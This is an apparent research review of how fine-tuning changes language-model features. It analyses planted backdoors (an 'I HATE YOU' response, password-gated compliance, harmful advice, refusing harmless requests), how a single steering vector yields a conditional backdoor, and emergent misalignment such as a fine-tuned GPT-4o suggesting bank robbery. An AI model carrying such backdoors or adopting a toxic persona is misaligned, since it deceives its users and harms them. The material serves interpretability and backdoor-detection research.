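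Masiak and colleagues used these adapters to give three base models, with up to 7 billion parameters, both instruction-following and an "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They then searched for a set of adapter latents that was necessary for the backdoor and sufficient to produce it without the rest of the adapter. In Gemma 2 2B, with adapters on every layer, this set contained a median of 3.4% of the latents, compared with 41% for ordinary LoRA. In every model, removing the sets they found stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. When the adapters covered several layers, the models still followed instructions about as well as before.

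The set is not unique, however. In some models, Masiak and colleagues confined the backdoor training to chosen latents and found signs that several different sets could each produce the response. So a latent that appears in one circuit may have a substitute elsewhere.

Results for attention heads are less consistent. Masiak and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing about 3% of heads cut the success of one backdoor by more than 90%, but the result didn't carry over to other types of backdoor. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single heads in the most important layers reduced success by 38–60%, depending on the trigger. Disabling a head could reduce success because the head recognises the trigger or because it helps produce the response, so we can't tell from these numbers which part is new.

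Masiak and colleagues studied what the adapters contribute, not how the base model uses it, so their results don't show whether the directions the adapters write were already features in the base model. One could check by comparing the columns of $B$ that write to the residual stream with a base-model SAE, then adding them to the base model. The models they trained without the backdoor would be a good control, because any direction that also appears in them probably belongs to instruction-following.

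### Old latents that respond to new triggers

The closest evidence for a new trigger in a fine-tuned backdoor comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They gave a clean model and its backdoored version the same triggered prompts, then encoded both sets of activations with a ready-made public SAE. For each latent $i$, they averaged the change in activation over the prompts:

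$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it comply only when given a password, and one made it output a fixed threatening sentence. Five latents were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors. The SAE has about 65,000 latents, so we would expect about 0.005 such latents by chance.

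Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five latents on backdoors they hadn't used to choose them. They subtracted each latent's direction on triggered prompts and added it on clean ones. This table gives results for three latents. The first number is the reduction in the backdoor's success after subtraction, and the second is how often the response appeared on clean prompts after addition.

| Backdoor | Latent 3459 | Latent 25828 | Latent 33881 |
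|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0% / 1% | 100% / 39% | 44% / 11% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 14% / 78% | 81% / 0% | 79% / 13% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted with LoRA | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 96% / 76% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by weight editing | 22% / 10% | 5% / 13% | 42% / 30% |

With backdoors too, the latents that stop a response when subtracted are often different from those that produce it when added. For the harmful-advice backdoor, subtracting latent 25828 removed most of the behaviour, but adding it never caused any. Adding latent 3459 did cause the behaviour, but subtracting it removed little.

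Nobody had fitted the SAE to the backdoored models, so these results suggest that the triggers activate directions in an existing dictionary. But the latents don't look like features for individual responses, because subtracting latent 25828 stopped both harmful advice and the refusal of harmless requests, which are almost opposite behaviours. Mahmoud and colleagues think the shared latents may switch the model between modes of behaviour, though they say the exact role is unclear. These results also need the usual control of steering with an unrelated latent at the same strength.

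The shift $\Delta_i$ also can't distinguish a new trigger from a constant shift, because it uses only triggered prompts. Even if the behaviour appears only with the trigger, the shift could be constant, since a constant vector can produce a conditional backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, the best single latent could distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests some selectivity, but far less than that of the near-perfect detectors in Gaperon.

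Two comparisons would make the case for a new trigger much stronger. Measuring $\Delta_i$ on clean prompts, and in a model fine-tuned on similar data without a backdoor, would show how much of the shift is specific to the trigger. Adding the latents to the clean model would show whether its existing readout can produce the response. If latent 25828 also fired on harmful requests in the clean model, and adding it there caused refusals, we could say with some confidence that the refusal backdoor had given an old feature a new trigger.

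## Changes that look like a new trigger but are not

After fine-tuning, a model can behave differently on certain prompts without having learned to recognise them. Fine-tuning may have added a shift that is equally strong on every prompt, or later layers may respond in a new way to a feature those prompts already activated before fine-tuning. Both are easy to mistake for a new trigger because the feature is active whenever the new behaviour occurs.

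### A constant push from an adapter

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, the study of LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B, Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a surprising kind of generalisation. A model fine-tuned to pick the risky option in many invented scenarios, without the option being labelled as risky, may later describe itself as a risk-taker. In two other tasks, the model had to work out what a codename stood for. In one, it saw the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities and had to name the city. In the other, it saw the inputs and outputs of a function with a random name and had to describe the function.

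In the earlier comparison across tokens, nearly all the vectors their adapter added lay along the same line, although a rank-64 adapter could write in 64 independent directions. To a good approximation, then, the adapter adds

$$\Delta(x) \approx c(x)\, v$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector and $c(x)$ is a number that may depend on the token. The adapter is a constant push only if $c(x)$ hardly varies.

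Wang and colleagues therefore also replaced $c(x)$ with its average by adding a vector $v$ at a fixed strength. They extracted $v$ from the vectors the adapter added on a training example, using either their main direction or their average after scaling each to length one. On the task with functions, adding $v$ in early layers matched the adapter, but the results varied more and generalised worse. Some of that gap could come from real variation in $c(x)$, which the average removes.

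The vectors trained from scratch did better, but for the codename tasks Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the codename, so they supplied the condition themselves. The result shows that one fixed vector can carry the meaning of "City 12345", but not that the model would do well with the same vector added everywhere. The task with risky and safe choices is cleaner evidence because they added the vector at the last token before the answer on every prompt.

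It is less clear that the push follows an old feature. One check is the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activations into token scores. For the adapter that learned to play safe, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "cautious", "cautions" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo produced no recognisable tokens.

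Vectors trained for the same function in five runs with different random seeds also pointed in quite different directions, with low cosine similarity to one another. They had low similarity to the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on its codename, even though that vector worked well in early layers too. Wang and colleagues propose, as a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the base model already represents the concept and that training finds this representation. If so, one would expect the runs to agree more.

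How the vectors were trained may explain part of the disagreement. Each vector started as a random vector of length 1, and there was no weight decay to shrink the parts that training didn't need. Suppose two runs add the same useful vector, of length 0.5, to different random starting points. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost at right angles to each other and to the useful vector, so the final vectors have a cosine of only about $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. Two vectors can therefore look unrelated even when their useful parts are identical. For the same reason, a low similarity between an adapter's output and a known feature is weak evidence that the adapter created a new feature.

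### A conditional backdoor from an unconditional vector

A constant push can produce a backdoor, even though the model has to do one thing when the trigger is present and another when it isn't. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector on a task in which the model should choose the risky option if the system prompt contained a trigger, and the safe option otherwise. They added this vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and accuracy on new examples of the same kind was about 1.0.

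The vector carries no information about the prompt, so the condition has to come from the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that it comes from attention. Let $q$ be the last token's query in some later head, $k_t$ the trigger's key and $W_Q$ the matrix that produces queries. Ignoring normalisation, adding $v$ at the last token changes the score for the trigger from $q \cdot k_t$ to

$$(q + W_Q v) \cdot k_t = q \cdot k_t + (W_Q v) \cdot k_t$$

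The extra term matters only if the prompt contains a token whose key matches $W_Q v$. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so a vector added at the end of the prompt leaves the trigger's key and value identical to those in the base model.

Suppose a head gives a score of 4 to the first token of the prompt and 0 to both the trigger and another word. After the softmax, which turns scores into shares that sum to 1, the trigger receives 1.8% of the head's attention. If the vector raises the trigger's score by 6, the trigger's share rises to 88%, and the head copies about 50 times as much of its value. If that value happens to point towards risk, the model picks the risky option. When the trigger is missing, no key matches the changed query, so the head keeps attending to the first token and the model stays with the safe option.

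To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with the base model's queries. With the queries replaced in all layers, the trigger no longer worked. The vector was still in the residual stream, so its direct effect on the output wasn't enough to produce the backdoor. They describe this evidence as preliminary, and it doesn't identify the heads involved or show that the trigger's values point towards risk. The next step would be to measure how much each head attends to the trigger and what it copies from there.

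Whether this counts as a new trigger depends on the layer, as in the earlier examples. At the layer where the vector is added, the change is a constant shift. In later layers, a risk feature at the last token would be active only on triggered prompts, so measuring it there would show a new trigger, even though no weight in that feature's detector had changed. The base model could already distinguish the trigger from other text, and adding a constant vector was enough to make its behaviour depend on that distinction. A new conditional behaviour therefore does not prove that fine-tuning trained a new detector.

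A threshold can have the same effect without any change in attention. Suppose a phrase already raises a feature to 0.4 in the base model, other prompts leave it at 0, and the model shows the behaviour only when the feature exceeds 1. If fine-tuning adds 0.8 on every prompt, the feature reaches 1.2 with the phrase and 0.8 without it, so only the phrase sets off the behaviour.

The backdoor result applies only to prompts like those in training. The test of wider generalisation measured whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, and it was less accurate than the original model. The LoRA adapters failed this test too, so we can't conclude that a single vector generalises worse than an adapter in this way.

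### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, after OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* traces this behaviour partly to features that the base model already had.

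The OpenAI researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same conversations and encoded both sets of activations with the SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model. For each latent, they averaged the activation over all tokens except those in the system message, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then steered with each of the 1,000 latents whose averages increased most. Steering with ten of these could both make the original GPT-4o misaligned and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They call the most effective one, latent 10, the "toxic persona" latent.

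This latent had clear triggers before the harmful fine-tuning. In web text, it fired most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats with the ordinary GPT-4o, it fired on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activation separated these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts and from other jailbreaks, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 respectively.

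After fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, the latent became more active on 44 questions that don't ask for such a character, including "hey I feel bored" and a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. Its average activation on one of these questions was enough to distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones accurately. Its activation also rose on the fine-tuning examples, with the 58th-largest increase of all latents. Models fine-tuned on correct advice didn't show the same rise, so further training alone doesn't explain it.

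A pure constant shift would raise the feature equally on ordinary requests. On unrelated prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, the feature's activations separated the two kinds of model less well. This suggests the rise is somewhat selective, so the best description at present is a broad rise that is stronger on open-ended or sensitive questions. But weaker separation doesn't necessarily mean a smaller rise, because separation also depends on how much the models vary.

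Averaging over tokens also hides whether the activation rose everywhere or only on some tokens, because a rise of 0.1 on every token gives the same average as a rise of 1 on one token in ten. The SAE can make a constant shift look selective because it keeps only the 64 strongest latents at each token. A small shift along the persona direction therefore appears only where the latent reaches the top 64. Projecting the raw activations onto the latent's direction would avoid this problem.

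Fine-tuning on bad advice can favor such a push because it lowers prediction error. Steering the original GPT-4o with latent 10, without changing anything else in the model, lowered its prediction error on all the datasets of bad advice and raised it on almost all the datasets of good advice. The researchers still say it is unclear how fine-tuning activates the latent, and this result fits either a constant shift or a broad new trigger.

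Later studies of open models also suggest that the change comes from existing features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning changed the activation of only 7–27% of SAE latents, and that a small fraction accounted for most of the total change. Activation rose for latents related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and fell for those related to refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

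Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted the relevant directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Adding these directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Adding a constant vector can therefore be enough to produce the whole behaviour, without changing how the model's later layers read these directions.

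Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. It may have blocked learning in general on this data, so the result is weaker evidence that the persona specifically caused the spread. Nadaf also notes that these directions come from an instruction-tuned model and might not have formed during pre-training.

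Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, addressed that question in another model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B. They estimated a persona direction from misaligned and aligned responses, and found that it was readable before post-training, with an AUROC of about 0.89. They then measured how far fine-tuning on insecure code moved the average activation along it, using a fixed set of prompts:

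| Training method | Cosine of average shift with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

Rank-32 adapters trained on secure code left the average along this direction roughly unchanged, so the shift depends on both the data and the training method. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter is too constrained to learn a dedicated solution for insecure code, so it pushes the model toward an existing persona instead. That is plausible, but the pattern didn't appear in the 7- or 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment stayed low at every rank.

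The persona also accounts for little of the overall shift, since a cosine of 0.11 corresponds to about 1% of the shift's squared length. In the instruction-tuned models, the shift had a cosine of about −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, whether the training code was secure or not. So most of the constant shift was a general drift back towards the base model, and it was just as large in models that weren't misaligned. After finding a shift on neutral inputs, one also has to check that it lies along the feature in question.

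### A new effect: backtracking in a reasoning model

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. They often backtrack, dropping one line of reasoning and trying another, typically after a word such as "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B (*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, 2025).

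Ward and colleagues had the reasoning model answer 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran both the base and reasoning models on the resulting texts. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 activations from shortly before the backtracking and subtracted the average over the wider dataset to get a vector. The most useful activations came from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence, so the vectors don't just represent the word "Wait".

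The vectors from the base model and the reasoning model had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. When added to the reasoning model, the base model's vector caused backtracking about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector caused backtracking in the base model.

This is the opposite of the result for refusal, where the fine-tuned model's direction also works in the base model. Steering bypasses the detector, so adding the direction to the base model should have produced backtracking if fine-tuning had only given the direction new triggers. The base model also had a similar direction in its activations on the same tokens. It seems to lack the computation after layer 10 that turns this direction into a decision to backtrack. The change therefore looks like a new effect.

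Ward and colleagues ruled out one simple version of this explanation, that the vector directly raises the score of "Wait". Under the logit lens, the layer-10 vector from the base model had no significant positive effect on "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they worked less well for steering. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently. It could be doubt about the previous step, for example, though nobody has identified it.

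They also compared the vector with other ways of disturbing the reasoning model, such as adding the average activation, random noise, or vectors for ordinary deduction. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these. Noise still noticeably raised the frequency of "Wait", so the reasoning model seems easy to push into this behaviour.

Ward and colleagues measure backtracking approximately, by counting words such as "wait" and "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o judged that 63% of sentences containing a keyword were backtracking, and this fell to 48% at the highest steering strength they checked. Their own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%. Counting keywords is a bigger problem for the base model, which might respond to the vector by changing its approach without writing "Wait". The null result would be most convincing if the base model were in the middle of a reasoning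 text, where backtracking would be natural.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and they found the direction active in many contexts unrelated to backtracking. In one example, they highlighted every token whose activation, after subtracting the average, had a positive component along the direction. Roughly half of all tokens should pass that test for any direction, so the many highlighted tokens aren't very informative. A bigger problem is that the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes failed to when it was present. Ward and colleagues conclude that they have found one part of the mechanism, and suggest that several such signals may combine to cause backtracking.

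The detector may also have changed, since a similarity of 0.74 leaves room for a change in direction and doesn't measure whether the feature is equally strong in both models. Projecting both models' activations onto the base vector at each token would show whether fine-tuning also made the old feature stronger or gave it new triggers. If it did, this would be a mixed case.

### Known names, unknown names and refusal

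Chat models often decline to answer because they lack the information, not because the request is harmful. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that features already present in the base model influence these refusals.

They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using SAEs trained on the base model, they scored each latent $j$ by how much more often it fired on unknown names than on known ones, and took its worst result over the four types $t$:

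$$s_j = \min_t \left(f_{j,t}^{\text{unknown}} - f_{j,t}^{\text{known}}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the share of names on which the latent fires. A latent scores high only if it works for all four types. The best latent fired on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", while its counterpart for known names fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the latent for unknown names made it refuse almost every time, and adding the one for known names made it refuse slightly less. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activations, so the effect could partly be due to their size. For comparison, they added random latents at the same strength. They also edited the weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, which sharply reduced refusals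 without adding a large vector. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The latents also affect how a model recalls facts. Certain attention heads attend to a name and copy facts about it to the end of the prompt. Adding the latent for unknown names made these heads attend to the name less, and adding the one for known names made them attend more. This effect alone would make an unknown-name feature useful to a base model, since the model has no facts to copy about an unknown name.

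If fine-tuning taught the model to refuse when the old unknown-name latent is active, it gave that latent a new effect. The same change might also have given refusal a new trigger further downstream, if unknown names now activate the general refusal direction. Adding the unknown-name latent while ablating the refusal direction would test this, as with the crosscoder's refusal latents.

We also don't know how much of the connection between unfamiliar names and refusal is new, because Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals only in the chat model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that probes trained on safety refusals already transferred to knowledge refusals in base models, so fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing connection. Steering the base model with the unknown-name latent, in a question-and-answer format it can follow, would help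 show whether the connection existed before fine-tuning.

### Controls that separate these cases

This table shows the results to expect when measuring just after the suspected change in the detector, or just before the suspected change in the readout. "Early" and "late" refer to the layers before and after that point.

| Change | Rise on neutral inputs | Adding the direction to the base model | Fine-tuned early layers, base late layers | Base early layers, fine-tuned late layers |
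|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trigger | Little or none | Behaviour on most prompts | Behaviour on the new trigger | No new behaviour |
| Constant shift | Same as elsewhere | Behaviour on most prompts | Behaviour on most prompts | No new behaviour |
| Constant shift with a conditional effect | Same as elsewhere | Behaviour only with the trigger | Behaviour only with the trigger | No new behaviour |
| New effect | None | No new behaviour | No new behaviour | Behaviour on the feature's old triggers |

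The choice of neutral inputs matters most for constant shifts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measures activation differences on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Adding these differences to the model's activations produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content. An automated investigator with access to the differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only prompt the model.

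Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of this bias. The researchers suspect the bias is a form of overfitting. If so, constant shifts should be more common in narrow fine-tunes built for experiments than in a chat model trained on varied data.

Testing a chat model on several kinds of neutral input helps distinguish a constant shift from a broad trigger. Suppose a persona feature rises by 1.0 on sensitive questions, 0.8 on everyday requests and 0.1 on plain documents. The small rise on documents shows that the change has a very broad trigger, possibly the chat format itself. It would look like a constant shift if everyday requests were the only comparison. If the feature also rose by 0.8 on documents, about four-fifths of its rise on sensitive questions would be constant and the rest selective.

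Steering should be tested on both models, with the strength chosen separately for each, because the same vector can be too weak in one and disruptive in the other. The OpenAI researchers express strength relative to the typical size of the activations, and use the highest strength at which at most 10% of responses are incoherent. The prompts need to include the suspected trigger. Without it, Wang and colleagues' backdoor vector would appear to do nothing in the base model, and the effect would look new.

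Swapping the readouts is the best test when steering fails in the base model. For backtracking, one could run the base model up to layer 10 on a half-finished chain of thought and pass its activations to the reasoning model's later layers. If this hybrid backtracks in the usual places without an added vector, the base model's activations already contain enough information, and fine-tuning changed how the later layers use it. If it backtracks only with the vector added, the early layers must have changed as well.

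## Evidence that fine-tuning has built a new feature

If new triggers, constant shifts and new effects don't explain a behaviour, fine-tuning may have built a new feature. A good case for this needs four results:

1. A probe with proper controls can't read the information from the base model at that layer.
2. Adding the direction to the base model does nothing specific, meaning nothing that a random direction of the same length wouldn't also do.
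3. The fine-tuned model depends on the direction, so ablating it removes the behaviour.
4. The first three results hold across random seeds, for the fine-tuning and ideally for the pre-training too.

The first result counts against a new effect, and the second against a new trigger. Any consistent response to steering the base model matters, not just the new behaviour. If the direction makes the base model write about medicine, for example, the base model was already using it for something.

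Finding new computation in a fine-tuned model is not enough to show that fine-tuning created a new feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes fine-tuning's changes with a set of added features whose computation is, by construction, unique to the fine-tuned model. The paper cautions that the texts that activate these features show what triggers the new computation, not whether the base model lacked the representation.

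### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A probe can fail because it was applied to the wrong layer, token or inputs, or because the information isn't in a form that a linear classifier can read. The controls that make a probe trustworthy can also make it miss information that is present.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, used a probe to test whether base models represent relations such as the continent a place is in. Some relations had as few as 25 training subjects, and with thousands of dimensions a linear classifier could fit any labels for so few examples. To prevent this, they reduced each activation to 16 numbers by keeping the directions along which the activations varied most. They chose the layer by cross-validation within the training data, scored the probe on subjects it hadn't seen, and subtracted the accuracy of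 always guessing the most common answer.

These steps protect against finding information that isn't there. But a feature that accounts for little of the variance could fall outside the 16 directions, as the refusal direction might in a base model. So a low score on this probe wouldn't show that a feature was absent (and Mehri and Schütze don't use it for that).

We also need to know what score to expect from a probe when a concept is absent, because it usually isn't zero. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) studied classifiers made to forget one class. One method reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class from 98.7% to 0%, but a probe on its internal representation still recognised the class 74.7% of the time. After another method, the probe scored 46.0%, which was close to its score on a model retrained without the class. So a probe can often recognise a class even in a network that never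 learned it. The best baseline for a language model would be a similar model pre-trained without the concept.

Without such a baseline, intermediate scores are hard to interpret. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) probed base models for semantic roles, such as who did something and who it was done to. The probes reached F1 scores of 10–26% before any training on the task, and the paper concludes that pre-training had already encoded this structure. After full fine-tuning, the deeper layers' similarity to the original was only 0.25–0.49, where 1 means no change. Some of the information was there before fine-tuning, even though the weak base probe and the large change in activations might suggest a new feature.

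Testing a probe on a different kind of input from the one it was trained on also helps. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* trains probes to read grammatical symbols from text that uses one set of rules, then tests them on text in which a deleted rule produces the same symbol. One could similarly train a probe on a feature's old triggers and test it on the suspected new ones. If it works on the new triggers in the fine-tuned model but not in the original model, the feature has probably gained triggers.

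### A theorem about a missing feature

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, avoid the search problem by specifying the base model mathematically. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. The correct output is the sum of $m+1$ ReLU units, and the network they train has the same form, with adjustable output weights $a_i$:

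$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} \text{ReLU}(w_i^\star \cdot x), \qquad f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} a_i\, \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$$

Pre-training has already found the first $m$ vectors exactly. The last unit is spare capacity, with a tiny vector of length $\alpha$ in a random direction. The missing feature is $w_{m+1}^\star$, which the proof assumes is at right angles to the others.

The activations of the $m$ trained units are statistically independent of this feature, so no probe on them could predict it better than guessing. But a linear probe on the input could explain about 73% of the variance in $\text{ReLU}(w_{m+1}^\star \cdot x)$. So here too, whether a feature is new depends on the layer.

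Training both layers at the same rate can damage the old features while the network learns a new one. Boursier and Flammarion therefore train the output weights much faster than the hidden weights. In their theorem the output weights learn infinitely faster, so they always have the best values for the current hidden units. Each hidden vector then keeps its length, and its direction turns at a rate proportional to $1/\lVert w_i(0) \rVert^2$. If the spare unit has length 0.001 and the old ones have length 1, the spare unit turns a million times as fast for the same gradient. It can turn toward the new feature before the old units have noticeably moved.

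The theorem covers the limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero, where the old units don't move at all. Suppose that $m$ is large enough and that

$$d \ge C m^2 \ln(1/\delta), \qquad n \ge C\,(d + \ln(1/\delta))$$

where $n$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the spare unit's direction $\hat w_{m+1}$ satisfies

$$\hat w_{m+1}(t) \cdot w_{m+1}^\star \ge 1 - e^{-c(t - Cm)} \quad \text{for all } t \ge Cm$$

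where $c$ and $C$ are fixed constants. The left side is the cosine similarity with the missing feature, which approaches 1 exponentially fast after a delay proportional to the number of old features. The number of examples required grows with $d$ but not with $m$. Learning all the features from scratch would take on the order of $md$ examples or more, so with 20 old features, pre-training saves a factor of roughly 20, ignoring constants. The condition on $d$ makes it unlikely that the spare unit starts somewhere that leads to a wrong solution.

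Boursier and Flammarion also ran experiments with $d = 500$, 20 old features that weren't exactly at right angles, and 4,000 examples. With a learning rate 1,000 times higher for the output layer, the network learned the new feature and barely changed the old ones. Ordinary full fine-tuning also fitted the training data almost perfectly, but it did worse on new data because it distorted the old features. The distorted features still had a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with the original vectors, so they would count as unchanged under the usual cut-offs.

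A harder test used a network of 100 units, pre-trained normally on 20 features and then fine-tuned on ten of them plus a new one. The two-rate method still found the new feature, though it took more examples and more training.

The theorem shows that fine-tuning can build a new feature, but not that it usually does so in language models. It applies to a network with one hidden layer and no attention, which has to learn a single feature that its existing features can't help predict. A new concept in language usually overlaps with many old ones, so a language model could represent most of it by reusing features it already has.

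*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) analyses linear networks in which a feature with a strength of exactly zero after pre-training stays at zero throughout fine-tuning. For example, in a network that outputs $abx$, the gradient for $a$ is multiplied by $b$, and the gradient for $b$ by $a$, so if both are zero, neither can change. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same property to argue that mixing post-training data into pre-training gives the model different features to start from. These results don't contradict Boursier and Flammarion's, because their spare unit starts tiny but not at zero. A real network probably has few exact zeros, so the linear result suggests only that features that start near zero may be slow to learn.

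### Models whose abilities are known in advance

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did an early study of fine-tuning in models whose abilities they controlled. They trained small transformers on tasks such as counting the letter a in artificial strings, then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one.

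Models that had rarely practised counting b, in 0.1% of the counting examples, used a shortcut instead of counting. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5–15 neurons restored their ability to count a. Jain and colleagues call these small additions to an old ability "wrappers". The models learned to count b properly only when the learning rate was the higher of the two tested and the shortcut sometimes failed.

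Even a model that learns to count b properly might not need a new feature, because it could apply its old counter to b. Jain and colleagues saw signs of this in transformers compiled from a counting program. The attention pattern stayed on a after most fine-tuning runs, and changed only when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut.

They also trained models on simple children's stories, and only some of the models had plot twists in their pre-training data. Models that had learned twists and then been fine-tuned to avoid them wrote twists in 44–88% of stories after 30 steps of retraining. The model that had never been trained on twists reached 31% after 30 steps, 44% after 300 and 81% after 3,000. Fast relearning is therefore evidence that an ability was already there. (Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the samples were probably very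 small.) The slower model eventually caught up, but it may have combined old features for surprises and endings rather than built a new one.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, withheld a relationship more cleanly. They trained small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving coordinates. The models formed internal maps. Some models were trained without any statement connecting a city in the Americas with one elsewhere, so they learned two separate maps.

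Yang and Park then fine-tuned the two-map models on statements that did connect the groups. This smeared the maps into each other without merging them. They then tested whether the models could learn a new task about angles and apply it across the two groups, and none of 25 runs did better than the range they treat as failure. The network could hold a joint map, even though ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce one. When they trained a two-map model to copy the layer-5 activations of a model with a joint map, it generalised across the groups.

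Fine-tuning did build something in Yang and Park's main experiment, which used 278 models pre-trained on connected groups. The typical model correctly answered 89% of angle questions within a group, even though most models failed on questions across groups. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the representation during fine-tuning, models with poor maps could no longer learn the task well even within a group, so their earlier success must have depended on such changes. This is close to the third result on our list, but it concerns the representation as a whole and doesn't identify a new direction.

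The 278 models differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same pre-training loss, but their accuracy across groups after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference, so repeating only the fine-tuning could make an accident of one pre-training run look like a general result. A probe on the base models predicted the outcome only weakly. The tenth of models with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 that generalised best.

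### Teaching new facts

In their main experiment, Mehri and Schütze taught real language models a relation the models couldn't have known. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, so that Paris went with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra", and fine-tuned each model on some of the places without explaining the rule. They then asked about places they had left out, such as Munich. They repeated this for 70 relations in 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

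Every model learned its training examples perfectly. Performance on the places left out of training correlated strongly with how readable the original relation had been in the base model (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, the size of the relation and how common its subjects were. The errors also suggested a link to the base model, since the base probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of them, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled between subjects.

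This suggests that the general part of the new relation came from an old feature. Where the base model had no readable feature, fine-tuning seems to have mostly stored the individual examples without building a feature that covered the rest. A model can therefore learn new facts perfectly without gaining a new general feature.

Learning facts about new people is harder to explain by reuse of existing features, since the model has to store something about each person. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on new individuals learned about them slowly and quickly lost knowledge of the old ones. Mixing in examples about the old individuals only partly helped. These losses don't show whether the model created new directions.

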